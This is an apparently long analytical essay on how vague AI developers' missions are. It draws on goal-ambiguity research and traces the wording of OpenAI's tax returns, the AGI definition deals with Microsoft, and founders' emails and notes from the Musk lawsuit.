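| Evaluative | How to judge progress | Share of performance indicators that are subjective or count workload instead of results | Worse on all four measures |
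| Priority | What comes first | Number of long-term goals and annual targets | Less effective managers |

The directive measure rests on the assumption that an agency has to write many rules when the law it works under is vague. Lee's most extreme case was the Occupational Safety and Health Administration, with about 62 pages of rules for each page of law, against an average of about 5. For the evaluative measure, coders read agencies' published performance plans and reports. A safety agency measures its workload when it counts inspections and its results when it counts injuries. On average, 55 per cent of the indicators in Lee's sample were subjective or about workload, and the share ranged from 6 to 94 per cent.

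A mission can be easy to understand and still leave most decisions open, like a hospital's goal of improving the health of its city. Chun and Rainey found that poor performance was associated mainly with this practical kind of vagueness.

The results do not prove that vague goals cause poor performance. Employees' opinions of their own agency are an imperfect measure of its performance. Some agencies also have harder jobs than others, and Chun and Rainey found more directive and evaluative ambiguity in those that dealt with complex problems. An agency trying to reduce poverty will struggle to say exactly what it should do, and it might look ineffective even if its goals are excellent. Chun and Rainey controlled for many other differences between agencies, but they could not control for all of them.

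The directive measure also gives a high ambiguity score to an agency that clarifies a vague law with hundreds of pages of rules, and a low score to one that leaves the law vague. Lee reports that agencies facing competing demands from many groups scored lower on this measure. The suggested explanation is that their administrators may prefer not to clarify a vague law, which would make the low score misleading.

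Older agencies had less directive ambiguity than younger ones but more priority ambiguity, perhaps because officials learn what a law requires while politicians keep adding to the agency's duties. Lee also found that agencies that received more attention from Congress, the president or the media tended to have more goals and softer measures of success, although this may be because agencies with sprawling duties attract more attention.

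Later researchers often take for granted that vague goals are linked to poor performance. *Navigating Ambiguity in Crisis* treats the link as established for public organisations, though Jung (2014), in *Extending the Theory of Goal Ambiguity to Programs*, noted that researchers had rarely tested it for individual government programmes.

The federal studies are better evidence about how vague goals affect established organisations than about how they affect new ones. The agencies in Lee's sample were 75 years old on average, so any enthusiasm that a vague goal inspired among their founders had gone long before anyone surveyed the staff. This may explain why the findings seem to contradict the cases in which vagueness helped.

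### Small numbers and single cases

Selivanovskikh and colleagues searched six databases for empirical studies of strategic ambiguity in organisational communication and ended up with only 22. From these they identified four aims that organisations pursue through ambiguity: to get different groups to collaborate, to stay flexible, to keep control, or to protect themselves from reputational damage and legal liability.

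For each aim, the review reports short-term benefits and long-term costs. The International Monetary Fund, for instance, used vague language about exchange rates in the 1990s, which let member states that disagreed appear united. This vagueness later contributed to coordination failures during currency crises. The restaurant chain Jack in the Box responded to a 1993 food poisoning outbreak with ambiguous statements that limited its immediate legal exposure, but press attention forced it to be clearer.

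The review finds the same pattern under all four aims, but its 22 studies include those by Jarzabkowski, Abdallah, Denis and their colleagues, so it gives little independent confirmation of their findings. It also excluded journals below a certain rank. Editors may prefer cases in which vagueness had a surprising benefit or a dramatic cost to those in which it made no difference, so the published cases may exaggerate its importance.

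Most studies of strategic ambiguity are qualitative and typically cover one organisation at a time, which Selivanovskikh and colleagues say limits comparison and makes the findings hard to generalise. The field also has no standard measure of ambiguity. Studies rarely include a similar organisation with a precise goal, so it is hard to tell how much of what happened was due to the wording, since museums with clear plans also overspend and hospital mergers can stall for many other reasons.

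Many of the organisations are also quite unlike an AI company. They include hospitals, universities, a public research funder and the Dutch border guard. Professors can ignore a dean for years and keep their jobs, which makes it easier for different interpretations of a goal to coexist. Company employees usually have less protection, but a few AI researchers whom every rival wants to hire may have more power over their employer than most professors do.

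Researchers have observed people working together under a vague goal without agreeing on what it means. There are also several examples of early benefits followed by trouble, but the evidence does not show how common that sequence is or how long it takes.

### Predictions for AI developers

These studies nevertheless suggest what to look for in AI developers with broad missions, and what would count against the theory.

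If a company's broad mission helps unite its early supporters, they should include people with incompatible views about AI, for example about how much to publish, who each find support in the mission. Both sides should launch projects, and the company should rarely reject one as contrary to its mission. If the early staff and donors already agreed about these questions, or joined because of the pay or the colleagues, the mission's breadth did little to unite them.

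The theory predicts that disputes about what the mission means will follow, and that their timing will depend on the decisions the company faces. As long as the company can fund every project, its researchers can keep their different interpretations, as the business school's staff did. A dispute becomes likely when money or computing power runs short, or when the company must make a choice that cannot satisfy both interpretations, such as whether to release a particular model. The theory predicts that both sides will then appeal to the mission. If people quarrel about salaries or personalities and hardly mention the mission, the theory explains little about the quarrel.

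The more powerful side will probably win these disputes, and the company is then likely to present that side's view as what the mission meant all along. The school came to define "international" by the dean's priority, and the pub's directors found that their bylaws already allowed what they needed to do. Leaders of an AI company are likewise likely to prefer reinterpreting the mission to amending it, especially where an amendment would need someone else's consent.

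This last prediction is true by definition if "power" means whatever the winners had. A fair test requires establishing, before the dispute, who can dismiss the directors, who controls the money, and whose departure would cripple the company. These may be different people. For example, a board can have the legal right to dismiss a chief executive while the staff and investors have the practical ability to bring that person back.

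Powerful people also tend to win when goals are precise, so their winning under a vague goal does not show that the vagueness helped them. Stronger evidence would be a step they avoided because the goal was vague, such as holding a vote or publishing an amendment. In the pub's case they avoided a vote, which makes the case more informative than its size would suggest. If a developer's leaders changed course only after openly rewriting their commitments, and faced no visible consequences for it, that would be evidence that the wording of the mission mattered less than the theory implies.

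## How vague are the AI developers' missions?

OpenAI's mission is to "ensure" that "artificial general intelligence" "benefits" "all of humanity". Each of these four phrases has at least two reasonable readings that would lead OpenAI to make different decisions.

### Four phrases in one sentence

"Ensure" could mean that OpenAI should build AGI itself, so that it controls how people use the technology, or that it should work for a good outcome whoever builds AGI. If OpenAI had $10 billion to spend, it should buy computers under the first reading, but under the second it might do better to pay for safety research at other companies or lobby for laws that bind all developers, including itself. The Charter allows both policies, since OpenAI wrote there that it would try to build safe and beneficial AGI directly, but would also consider its mission fulfilled if its work helped others to do so.

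"Artificial general intelligence" could mean only a future system, or it could also include the models that lead up to it. The difference matters when a chatbot gives somebody dangerous medical advice. A manager who thinks the mission is about a future system may regard today's chatbot mainly as a way to fund research, and may move staff from medical safety to the next model. A manager who thinks the mission already covers the chatbot has a reason to keep those staff working on medical safety.

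"Benefits" could mean access to the technology or a share of the money it makes. OpenAI has claimed credit for both. Its *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* lists free access to ChatGPT among the organization's accomplishments for 2023 and also mentions a study of basic income, or regular cash payments to everyone. The nonprofit itself gave about $7.6 million in grants in 2024. A company that equates benefit with access will serve free users at a loss, while one that equates it with money might charge every user the full price and give the profits away. The second approach would be much better for a farmer with no internet connection.

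"All of humanity" can mean every person or humanity as a whole. For example, a translation model might save seven billion people $100 a year each but put a million translators out of work. Someone who adds up gains and losses would release the model at once, because the total gain is $700 billion a year, but someone who thinks that AGI must benefit each person would first want a plan to compensate the translators.

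Two readings of each of the four phrases give sixteen versions of the mission. Some would lead to similar conduct, but someone who believed in one version could still think that a company faithfully following another had abandoned its purpose.

### The definition of AGI

OpenAI has defined only the hardest of the four phrases. The Charter's test for AGI, that systems "outperform humans at most economically valuable work", excludes a good deal, including a program that only plays chess, however well it plays. But "most" needs a unit of measurement, and the Charter doesn't give one.

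In a hypothetical economy of 100 workers, forty have desk jobs and earn 60 per cent of all wages, while the other sixty do physical work and earn 40 per cent. An AI system outperforms people at every desk job but at no physical job. The system is AGI if "most" refers to wages, but not if it refers to the number of workers.

If work is measured by wages, a system could also stop counting as AGI because it succeeded. Suppose competition from the system halves the pay for desk work. Desk jobs would fall from 60 units of wages in 100 to 30 in 70, or about 43 per cent, which is less than half. Other parts of the definition are ambiguous too. "Outperform humans" could mean doing better than the average worker or better than the best one, and "economically valuable" seems to leave out unpaid work such as looking after one's own parents.

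For years OpenAI dealt with these gaps by leaving its board to decide when the company had reached AGI. The decision was worth a lot of money because Microsoft, which began investing in OpenAI in 2019, had a licence that covered only technology developed before AGI. In principle, the board could cut Microsoft off from new systems by deciding that they counted as AGI.

The two companies later made the test more specific. In December 2024 the news site The Information reported that a 2023 agreement between them tied AGI to systems able to generate about $100 billion in profit. Profit is easier to check than the Charter's definition, but it doesn't measure how capable a system is. A mediocre chatbot might earn $100 billion from advertising, while a system that outperformed people at every job would earn nothing if OpenAI gave it away.

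In October 2025, as part of the recapitalisation, OpenAI and Microsoft changed the test for AGI again. If OpenAI declared that it had reached AGI, a panel of independent experts would have to verify this. Microsoft's rights to models and products would run until 2032 and include systems built after AGI. In April 2026 the companies agreed that OpenAI's payments to Microsoft would continue until 2030 regardless of technological progress, up to a total cap, so much less money now depends on what "AGI" means.

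When a great deal of money depended on the term "AGI", OpenAI and Microsoft replaced it, first with a sum of money, then with a panel, and finally, in part, with a date. OpenAI could evidently be precise about AGI when someone insisted. Microsoft could insist because OpenAI needed its money and computers, whereas the people the mission is supposed to benefit have nothing comparable to withhold.

Researchers disagree about whether the looseness of "AGI" does any harm. Borhane Blili-Hamelin and colleagues argued in a 2025 paper that the field should stop treating AGI as its guiding goal. One of their objections was that the term creates an illusion of consensus, in which people with different goals believe they share one. The paper treats as a fault what Eisenberg called unified diversity. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues would prefer researchers to name specific goals and argue about those.

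Other researchers want to keep the term "AGI" but define it more precisely. In 2023, Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed grading AI systems by how well they perform and how many kinds of tasks they can do. On their scale, a "competent" AGI would do most non-physical tasks at least as well as the median skilled adult. People could then debate which level a system has reached instead of whether AGI has arrived, and outsiders could check the answers against test results. They would still not know which level a company's mission refers to.

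There is also a case for leaving the word loosely defined. The historian of science Hans-Jörg Rheinberger argued that geneticists made progress for decades without a fixed definition of the gene, partly because laboratories could use the word in different ways. A strict early definition might have excluded what they later discovered. AI researchers could make the same argument about intelligence, since few people in 2018 expected AI systems to write good software before they could reliably fold laundry.

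That argument works better for a research field than for a company's mission. Geneticists gained no legal rights by declaring that they had found a gene, and no single laboratory could settle the question for the others. OpenAI, by contrast, is pursuing AGI and also decides, at least initially, whether it has achieved it.

### OpenAI's tax returns from 2016 to 2024

An American nonprofit must describe its mission every year in its tax return, Form 990, and until recently OpenAI's returns used quite different words from its sentence about AGI. Willison (2026) points out in *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement* that the tax authority can use this description to judge whether a nonprofit still deserves its tax exemption.

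In its return for 2016, which the data site Siviq reproduces, OpenAI said its goal was to advance "digital intelligence" for the good of "humanity as a whole", "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". It said it wanted to help the world build "safe AI technology", to spread the benefits "as widely and evenly" as possible, and to "openly share our plans and capabilities along the way". OpenAI (2017) used almost the same words about openness when it registered as a charity in California.

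The wording then changed in stages.

| Wording in the mission statement | First return | Last return |
|---|---|---|
| "openly share our plans and capabilities" | 2016 | 2017 |
| "humanity as a whole" | 2016 | 2019 |
| "safe AI technology" | 2016 | 2023 |
| benefits "as widely and evenly distributed as possible" | 2016 | 2023 |
| "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return" | 2016 | 2023 |
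| "general-purpose artificial intelligence" | 2021 | 2023 |
| "safely benefits humanity" | 2022 | 2023 |
| "artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity" | 2024 | – |

The years given are the years the returns cover, and OpenAI signed most of the returns late in the following year. The 2018 return omits the sentence about openness, but according to Siviq's *Openai Foundation Fka Openai Inc*, OpenAI signed that return on 15 November 2019, months after it had created its for-profit subsidiary. OpenAI signed the 2024 return on 17 November 2025, about three weeks after it announced the recapitalisation. Dating the changes in wording by the year on the form would therefore place both too early.

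Some edits look small but change what the company undertakes to do. Until 2020, OpenAI's stated goal in its tax returns was to "help the world build" safe AI. In its return for 2021 (reproduced on the data site Intellispect), the goal was to "develop and responsibly deploy" safe AI technology itself. This change moves the tax wording from one reading of "ensure" towards the other.

For a time, OpenAI's returns also described its mission in two different ways. At the top of its return for 2020, OpenAI described its goal as advancing digital intelligence. In the list of the year's accomplishments, it called its mission "the development of Artificial General Intelligence that benefits humanity". The return for 2021 has a similar mismatch. This looks more like untidy drafting than a strategy, though it left readers with two descriptions to choose between.

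#### How long was "safely" there?

Press accounts of OpenAI's 2024 return focused on the removal of "safely" from its mission statement. The word had appeared in only two of nine returns, those for 2022 and 2023, as Willison's year-by-year comparison also shows. Alnoor Ebrahim, a professor of management at Tufts University, noticed the removal while reading the return and correctly wrote that OpenAI "used to say" that it aimed to build AI that "safely benefits humanity". Fortune (2026) wrongly reported that the word was in every earlier filing.

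Fortune's broader point is better supported. The adverb lasted two years, but all eight returns from 2016 to 2023 mention "safe AI technology", and the mission statement for 2024 does not mention safety.

The mission sentence in OpenAI's 2018 Charter already lacked the word "safely", so that wording was not new in 2025. In the next sentence, OpenAI promised to attempt to build "safe and beneficial AGI". For years, OpenAI had this public mission and a longer version in its tax returns, and in the 2024 return it replaced the longer version with the public one. People who say that OpenAI removed safety from its mission are right about the tax returns, but OpenAI can fairly say that its best-known mission sentence is the one it published in 2018.

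The deletion is weak evidence that OpenAI came to care less about safety. A company might reasonably want one mission instead of two, and OpenAI still wrote about AI that "safely benefits humanity" when describing its new safety committee in the same return. But the shorter statement gives outsiders fewer phrases to hold the company to.

#### Money and fairness

The phrase about financial return lasted longer than "safely". ABC News' *Documents show OpenAI's long journey from nonprofit to $157B valued company* reports that it was already in OpenAI's 2016 application for tax exemption. It stayed in every tax return until the one for 2023. So for years after it began taking investors' money, OpenAI still described itself as free from the need to generate a financial return.

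The phrase could be a promise to put people before profit, or just a remark that a nonprofit has no shareholders to satisfy. Creating the capped-profit company arguably broke the promise, but the remark remained literally true of the nonprofit parent.

OpenAI had briefly been clearer about what pursuing its mission meant. In its return for 2022, it wrote that its related organisations, including the for-profit subsidiary, were legally bound to pursue the mission, and explained that this meant following "uncompromised principles of safety and broad benefit", "unencumbered by profit incentives". In the return for 2023, signed in November 2024, OpenAI kept the statement about the legal obligation but dropped the explanation. This made the mission vaguer, but a reader who compared only the mission statements at the top of the two forms would have missed the change because they were the same.

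The deletion of "evenly" from the return for 2024 attracted less notice than the deletion of "safely", although "evenly" may have been the more specific word. Economists have standard ways to measure how evenly income is distributed, and with some effort they could apply them to the benefits of AI. "All of humanity" implies that everyone should benefit, but it allows one person to receive a billion dollars and another to receive a free chatbot.

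### Scores on four dimensions

The scores below roughly compare the developers on the four dimensions of goal ambiguity. They are judgements about the missions' wording alone. Chun and Rainey's own measures can't be used because a company's mission has no underlying law whose pages can be counted and no official list of performance indicators. A score of 0 means the wording settles the matter, 1 that it leaves minor doubts, 2 that it settles something important but leaves most questions open, and 3 that it settles almost nothing.

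| Dimension | OpenAI now | OpenAI's 2016 return | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mission comprehension (what it means) | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Directive (what to do) | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Evaluative (how to judge progress) | 3 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Priority (what comes first) | 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 |

OpenAI's current mission scores worst on comprehension because it depends on a disputed technical term, "artificial general intelligence". "Advanced AI", in Anthropic's mission, is also imprecise, but readers can understand the mission without knowing exactly which systems count. The same is true of "AI" in Google DeepMind's mission and "digital intelligence" in OpenAI's 2016 tax return.

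On the directive dimension, Google DeepMind's mission names building AI as its activity, while Anthropic's names developing and maintaining it. "Maintaining" suggests some duty to look after systems once they are in use. Both companies say they will do this responsibly, without saying what that involves. OpenAI's 2016 tax return also named activities, such as helping the world to build safe AI and sharing plans. Its current mission uses "ensure", which commits OpenAI to a result without specifying the means.

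None of the three current missions contains a measure of progress. In 2030, an economist might judge whether AI had benefited humanity by incomes, a doctor by life expectancy and a union by the number of jobs, and the missions would give no reason to prefer one measure to another. The wording in the 2016 return is slightly better because "widely and evenly" identifies something to measure.

Anthropic's mission scores 2 for priority because "long-term" ranks lasting benefit above quick benefit. That ranking could matter when a profitable product carries a distant risk. The mission in OpenAI's 2016 tax return can be read as putting benefit to humanity ahead of financial return, but it did not rank safety against openness. The current missions of OpenAI and Google DeepMind do not rank any goals.

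Out of a possible 12, OpenAI's current mission scores 11, the version in its 2016 return 7, Anthropic's 8 and Google DeepMind's 9. Another reader could easily move any of these by a point or two, so the order of the companies means little. Scores also vary between versions of the same company's mission. Amodei's version of Anthropic's, "that AI benefits everyone", would score about 10, almost as high as OpenAI's current one. The difference between OpenAI's two texts is somewhat firmer because it rests on particular phrases that OpenAI later removed.

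### Three decisions

Scores can seem arbitrary. A more practical test is whether a mission would stop a company from doing something controversial. Suppose each developer is deciding whether to sell advertising in its chatbot, whether to withhold a powerful model from the public, and whether to take a military contract for software that helps shoot down missiles.

| Decision | OpenAI now | OpenAI's 2016 return | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
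|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sell advertising | Allowed | Disputable | Allowed | Allowed |
| Withhold a model | Allowed | Disputable | Allowed | Allowed |
| Take a military contract | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |

Advertising pays for free access, so a company can defend it as a way to bring AI to people who can't afford a subscription. Opponents can reply that it also gives the company a reason to keep users talking for longer than is good for them. Both arguments fit all three current missions. An opponent at Anthropic could appeal to "long-term benefit", though a supporter would answer that the company needs revenue to survive in the long term. An employee who relied on the 2016 return would have a better case against advertising, because selling users' attention to satisfy investors looks like a response to the kind of pressure that OpenAI claimed to be free from.

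Staff at any of the three companies can cite its current mission to support either withholding a model or releasing it, as could the two people at OpenAI who disagreed about publishing. The word "responsibly" makes withholding a little easier for Anthropic and Google DeepMind to defend, but it doesn't forbid release. Under its 2016 wording, OpenAI would have had to explain why it was not sharing its capabilities. But that wording said only that OpenAI "want[ed]" to share them, so withholding them would have disappointed people without clearly breaking a promise.

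The military contract raises the strongest objection to OpenAI's current wording. Enemy soldiers are part of humanity, and a better missile defence may help one side win a war against them. If "all of humanity" means that AGI must harm nobody, OpenAI should refuse the contract. But the same reading would also forbid a translation model that puts translators out of work, and probably every useful product OpenAI has made. Nobody can apply that reading consistently, so people weigh gains against losses instead, which makes the contract allowable again.

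None of the three current missions rules out any of the three decisions, but it would be easy to write one that did. For example, a mission to publish every model within a year and take no money from advertisers or armed forces would rule out all three.

The missions do exclude some conduct. OpenAI could not openly plan to keep AGI for its shareholders alone, and none of the companies could build a weapon meant to kill everyone. But their boards are unlikely to debate anything close to these limits. Many ordinary organisations' missions would exclude no more, but most of those organisations don't offer their mission as a reason to trust them with a technology that they themselves call dangerous.

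### The specific commitments OpenAI has published

A company with a vague mission can still make specific commitments elsewhere. Quinn's defence of broad goals depends on leaders becoming specific at some point, and OpenAI has published a fair amount of detail.

OpenAI's 2018 Charter adds several commitments to its mission sentence. OpenAI promised to avoid enabling uses of AI that harm humanity or unduly concentrate power, and wrote that its primary fiduciary duty is to humanity. A fiduciary duty is an obligation to act in someone else's interest, so this sentence states whose interests come first, which the mission doesn't. OpenAI also promised to help a rival project under certain conditions and warned that it expected to publish less in future. An outsider could check these two statements against events, whereas the commitments about harm and power depend on how one interprets words such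 as "unduly".

Some of the detail is in the tax returns. In its 2022 return, OpenAI reported that its partnership agreement had to put the nonprofit's charitable purposes ahead of maximising profits for other participants. The agreement therefore ranks two aims that the mission does not, and a contract carries more weight than a statement on a website. The 2023 return listed OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a policy on testing models for dangerous abilities. The 2024 return described a new safety committee that spent 90 days preparing recommendations in five areas, and said the company had adopted them.

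In April 2026 Altman published further principles under five headings: democratisation, empowerment, universal prosperity, resilience and adaptability. They are more specific than the mission about what OpenAI means by benefit, since they cover both wide access to AI and a wide share in the wealth it creates. They give less guidance on what to do when the principles conflict. For example, empowerment is a reason to release a capable model, but resilience may be a reason to hold it back. Under adaptability, OpenAI expects to revise its positions as it learns.

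These documents suggest that OpenAI has been specific about some things. The mission sentence alone scores 3 on the directive dimension, but a fair score for the mission together with these documents would be 1 or 2. The score on priorities improves less, because the principles again list several good things without ranking them.

The details are also easier to change than the mission. OpenAI can issue a new edition of the Preparedness Framework or new principles whenever it likes, and it replaced the partnership arrangements when it changed its structure. A researcher who objects to a model's release can cite the current framework, but it may no longer contain the sentence she relied on.

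## Did OpenAI's founders keep the mission vague on purpose?

OpenAI's founders knew their goal was broad, and they chose its wording partly to attract researchers. But the emails and notes that became public through Elon Musk's lawsuit contain no proposal to keep the mission vague so that people who disagreed would support it. The clearest example of deliberately noncommittal wording is in co-founder Greg Brockman's private notes from 2017, and it concerned whether OpenAI would stay a nonprofit, not what its mission meant.

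Lawyers for the two sides chose much of this evidence, and some of the emails are redacted. The absence of a proposal to keep the mission vague is therefore only weak evidence that nobody made one.

Broad wording alone doesn't show intent. One sign would be a private statement that contradicts a public one, for example if a founder told donors that everyone would get AI for free but told a colleague that he planned to sell it. Another would be a draft in which one founder proposed precise wording and another deleted it to avoid a quarrel. The founders might also have explained the mission differently to different audiences and relied on them not to compare what they had heard.

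### "For the good of the world"

On 24 June 2015, almost six months before OpenAI was founded, Sam Altman emailed Elon Musk a plan for an AI laboratory. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, a collection of the founders' correspondence, reproduces the email. A foundation would own the technology and use it "for the good of the world", and when it wasn't obvious what that required, "the 5 of us would decide". Altman suggested that the five should be himself, Musk and the technology billionaires Bill Gates, Pierre Omidyar and Dustin Moskovitz. Musk replied, "Agree on all".

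Altman evidently knew that the phrase would not settle every case. But he told Musk so and proposed a way to decide the unclear cases, much like a charity director who tells donors that her board will decide how to divide the money. Musk also treated the problem as one of control. When Altman asked him for money that October, Musk answered that governance was critical because he didn't want to fund something that went in "the wrong direction", according to The Verge's *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman* (2026). He did not ask Altman to state the goal more exactly.

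Altman once proposed a precise rule. On 20 November 2015, he told Musk that the bylaws would require the board's consent before anyone released technology that might endanger humanity, and that researchers' contracts would mention this requirement. The bylaws that took effect on 4 January 2016, which OpenAI attached to its *Initial Registration Form* (2017) in California, contain no such rule.

This is the best candidate for a precise rule that the founders considered and dropped, but the emails do not show why they dropped it. Altman had suggested the rule for a laboratory attached to Y Combinator, the start-up investor he ran, and Musk objected to that arrangement the same day. A lawyer may also have thought the rule unnecessary, because the bylaws already put the board in charge of all OpenAI's activities.

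### Drafting the announcement

The founders wrote the public version of the mission with recruitment in mind. Brockman told Musk on 22 November that the announcement should above all appeal to researchers, "or at least the subset we want to hire". Musk preferred an announcement that would make the general public "root for us to succeed", and a separate, longer and more detailed text for recruits.

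Musk wanted the public text to link to the recruits' version, so anyone could have compared them. This suggests that the two texts were not a way to tell each audience what it wanted to hear, since a founder who depended on the two groups understanding the mission differently would not have wanted the texts linked.

On 8 December Musk sent Altman a draft of the opening, which described OpenAI's goal as developing digital intelligence in whatever way was "most likely to benefit humanity as a whole". Altman replied about an hour later and kept that sentence word for word. In the next sentence, Musk had written that the power of AI should evolve "toward the future desired by the sum of humanity". Altman replaced this with a statement that AI should "not be concentrated in the hands of the few".

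Neither draft specified who must benefit, by how much or by when. Nobody in this exchange proposed a more precise mission, so there was none to reject. If Altman and Musk disagreed about what would benefit humanity, they apparently either didn't notice or didn't think a press release was the place to discuss it.

Musk nevertheless called it "super important" to get the opening of the release right, and wrote that "the whole point of this release is to attract top talent". This shows he wanted the mission to attract researchers, but not that he thought vagueness would attract them. The founders also used money. The day after the launch, OpenAI raised the founding team's salaries from $175,000 to $275,000 and asked each of them to promise to ignore counteroffers.

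The broad wording was largely Musk's own, so if someone made the mission vague on purpose in December 2015, he is at least as likely to have done it as the people he later sued.

### What OpenAI told the authorities

OpenAI filed its certificate of incorporation in Delaware on the same day that Musk and Altman exchanged drafts. Its stated purpose was to fund research, development and distribution of AI technology, and OpenAI would "seek to open source technology for the public benefit when applicable". The words "seek to" and "when applicable" give OpenAI wide discretion, but this looks like ordinary legal drafting. Charities commonly give themselves broad legal purposes so that they don't have to amend the certificate whenever their work changes.

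The Verge's list attributes the sentence about artificial general intelligence (AGI) to the December 2015 certificate, but the scan of that certificate in OpenAI's California registration has the wording about open source instead. The AGI sentence probably comes from a later amendment, so it isn't evidence of what the founders intended in 2015.

OpenAI was much more specific when it applied for tax exemption on 1 September 2016. ABC News quotes it as writing that it did "not plan to play any role in developing commercial products or equipment". It also wrote that it had no plans for joint ventures with for-profit companies, and it called regularly sharing its research "central to the mission". These statements are hard to reconcile with a policy of staying vague about everything. They were also stricter than what the founders told other people.

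| Date | Audience | On sharing research | On making money |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2015 | Musk, in private | The founders would keep discussing what to release | Researchers would have "significant financial upside", unconnected to what they built |
| December 2015 | Delaware | OpenAI would seek to open-source technology "when applicable" | Not for anyone's private gain |
| March 2016 | A fact checker at the magazine *Wired* | Giving research away was best for now, but perhaps not later | Not discussed |
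| May 2016 | Google's policy staff (planned remarks) | Other companies could keep their technology proprietary | OpenAI might earn revenue one day |
| September 2016 | Tax authority | Sharing was central to the mission | No plan to develop commercial products |

That January, Ilya Sutskever, another founder, had told his colleagues that it would make sense to become less open as they got closer to building AI. The founders did not share their private doubts about openness with the tax authority, so an official who read only the tax application might have expected OpenAI to give away its research indefinitely.

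They made some of those doubts public, however. In an answer to *Wired* that Musk approved, Brockman said that it might be better not to share a dangerous technology immediately. The statements about money don't quite contradict each other either, because someone can have no plan to sell anything and still think that he might one day. The differences suggest that the founders emphasised whatever each audience cared about. But OpenAI gave the tax authority definite statements of its plans, not vague ones, and those plans later changed.

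### The talks on a for-profit arm

In 2017 the founders concluded that they needed far more computing power. Sutskever wrote in July that OpenAI should go from 600 graphics processors, the chips used to train AI, to 5,000 as soon as possible, and that the hardware for AGI might eventually cost up to $10 billion. That month Brockman reported that he and Sutskever shared Musk's view that the nonprofit structure "may not be the right one now". Brockman then emailed Musk a possible path in which OpenAI would stay a nonprofit until the end of 2017, operate as a for-profit company from 2018, and later become a government project.

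OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026) reproduces notes from a call that September. Musk said they needed to turn the nonprofit into something "essentially philanthropic" that was also a company. He added that they "must tell the story and not lose moral high ground", which might mean explaining the change honestly or making it look better than it was.

During the call Sutskever suggested a narrower mission, to minimise existential risk (the danger of human extinction or a comparable disaster) "by building friendly AGI". This might have mattered, because a company with that mission would find it harder to justify selling a writing assistant than one that exists to benefit humanity. But the talks broke down within weeks, and there is no sign in the notes that anybody rejected Sutskever's wording because it was too precise.

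The negotiations broke down over control. One proposal would have given Musk 51.2 per cent of the shares, and Altman, Brockman and Sutskever about 11 per cent each. Musk wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control", though he expected this to change quickly. On 15 September he had a public benefit corporation registered for the purpose. Five days later Brockman and Sutskever told him that OpenAI's goal was "to make the future good and to avoid an AGI dictatorship", and that his terms could make him the dictator.

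Brockman and Sutskever's email is good evidence that the founders had not understood one another. The two admitted that they had been "careless" in thinking about control, because it had seemed arrogant to plan for success. They asked Altman, "Is AGI truly your primary motivation?" If the founders had knowingly used a vague mission to cover up their disagreements, they would hardly have needed to ask each other this two years later. Yet some of the silence was deliberate. Brockman and Sutskever also wrote that they had kept their concerns to themselves because they were afraid of harming the relationship or losing Musk and Altman as partners.

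Musk answered that they should leave or continue as a nonprofit, and that he would stop funding OpenAI until they made "a firm commitment to stay". Altman replied that he was still "enthusiastic about the non-profit structure!" Shivon Zilis, Musk's go-between, reported that another potential donor, Holden Karnofsky, might give more if OpenAI stayed a nonprofit. Both donors apparently wanted a commitment more specific than a promise to benefit humanity.

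### Brockman's notes

On 6 November 2017, Brockman wrote privately about what to tell Musk, who wanted him and Sutskever to commit to the nonprofit. The two had concluded that "we truly want the b-corp", meaning a public benefit corporation. According to OpenAI, Musk's terms included two more board seats for himself and a promise from Brockman and Sutskever not to quit for some time.

Brockman decided that he "cannot say that we are committed to the non-profit", because "if three months later we're doing b-corp then it was a lie". He concluded that they should instead say they had concerns and wanted "to see the fundraising landscape".

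This fits strategic ambiguity better than anything the founders wrote about the mission. Brockman looked for a statement that would stay true whether or not OpenAI became a company and would keep Musk on good terms in the meantime. He was also trying not to lie. But if Musk heard only about the fundraising landscape, he would not have learned what Brockman and Sutskever wanted. Further on, Brockman wrote that Musk could correctly complain that "we weren't honest with him in the end".

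OpenAI says Brockman and Sutskever never accepted Musk's terms, because it would have been deceptive to accept them and then create a company without him. It also says they had shared their preference with Musk and his staff. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers was less charitable in her order refusing to end the case before trial. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Are diary entries of Greg Brockman for OpenAI Elon Musk's best evidence* (2026) quotes her finding that the notes "could be read to suggest that Brockman intended to deceive". In that passage she wrote that a statement of commitment would be "a lie", but she left out Brockman's condition about the following three months. With the condition included, it looks more like Brockman was refusing to make a promise he might break.

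Other entries are harder to explain away. Six days after telling Musk that they wanted to raise money within the nonprofit, Brockman wrote that "maybe we should just flip to a for-profit" and that making money "sounds great and all", according to The Verge's *His story will correctly be that we weren't honest with him*. Bloomberg Law's *Musk's Lawyer Pushes OpenAI's Brockman to Give Back $29 Billion* (2026) reports that Musk's lawyer also questioned him about an entry in which he wrote, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?"

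Brockman testified that his journal contained disorganised, sometimes contradictory thoughts, according to Lopatto (2026). This is believable, since on 6 November he also wrote that "it'd be wrong to steal the non-profit from him". The journal is better evidence of what Brockman considered than of what he decided. It shows that he thought about money and knew Musk would object to a for-profit company without him. In the published entries, Brockman doesn't discuss what benefiting humanity means or whether to keep its meaning unclear.

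### What was Musk promised?

Musk says that when he funded OpenAI's creation, Altman and Brockman agreed to keep it a nonprofit, as Beaty and O'Brien (2024) reported when he first sued. OpenAI's lawyers told the court that nobody had promised OpenAI would stay a nonprofit forever, according to PBS's *Elon Musk tells his side of OpenAI's beginnings in trial*.

Both sides can quote Musk's own emails. In November 2015 he proposed a "pure play" charity with a "crystal clear focus" on distributing AI widely. OpenAI (2024) emphasises in *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit* that he told Altman the same month that it was "probably better to have a standard C corp with a parallel nonprofit" (a C corp is an ordinary company). Altman also sent him the terms for OpenAI's planned for-profit partnership in August 2018, months before OpenAI announced it. Musk therefore knew about the for-profit plans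 by then, but this doesn't show what Altman and Brockman had told him when he was making most of his donations.

Before the trial, the judge saw "plenty of evidence" that OpenAI's leaders had given assurances about keeping the nonprofit structure, according to New India Abroad's *Musk lawsuit over OpenAI for-profit conversion can head to trial*. The jury found that Musk had sued too late, so neither the jury nor the judge decided whether anyone had deceived him, according to PC Gamer's *I read every document in the Musk vs Altman case*.

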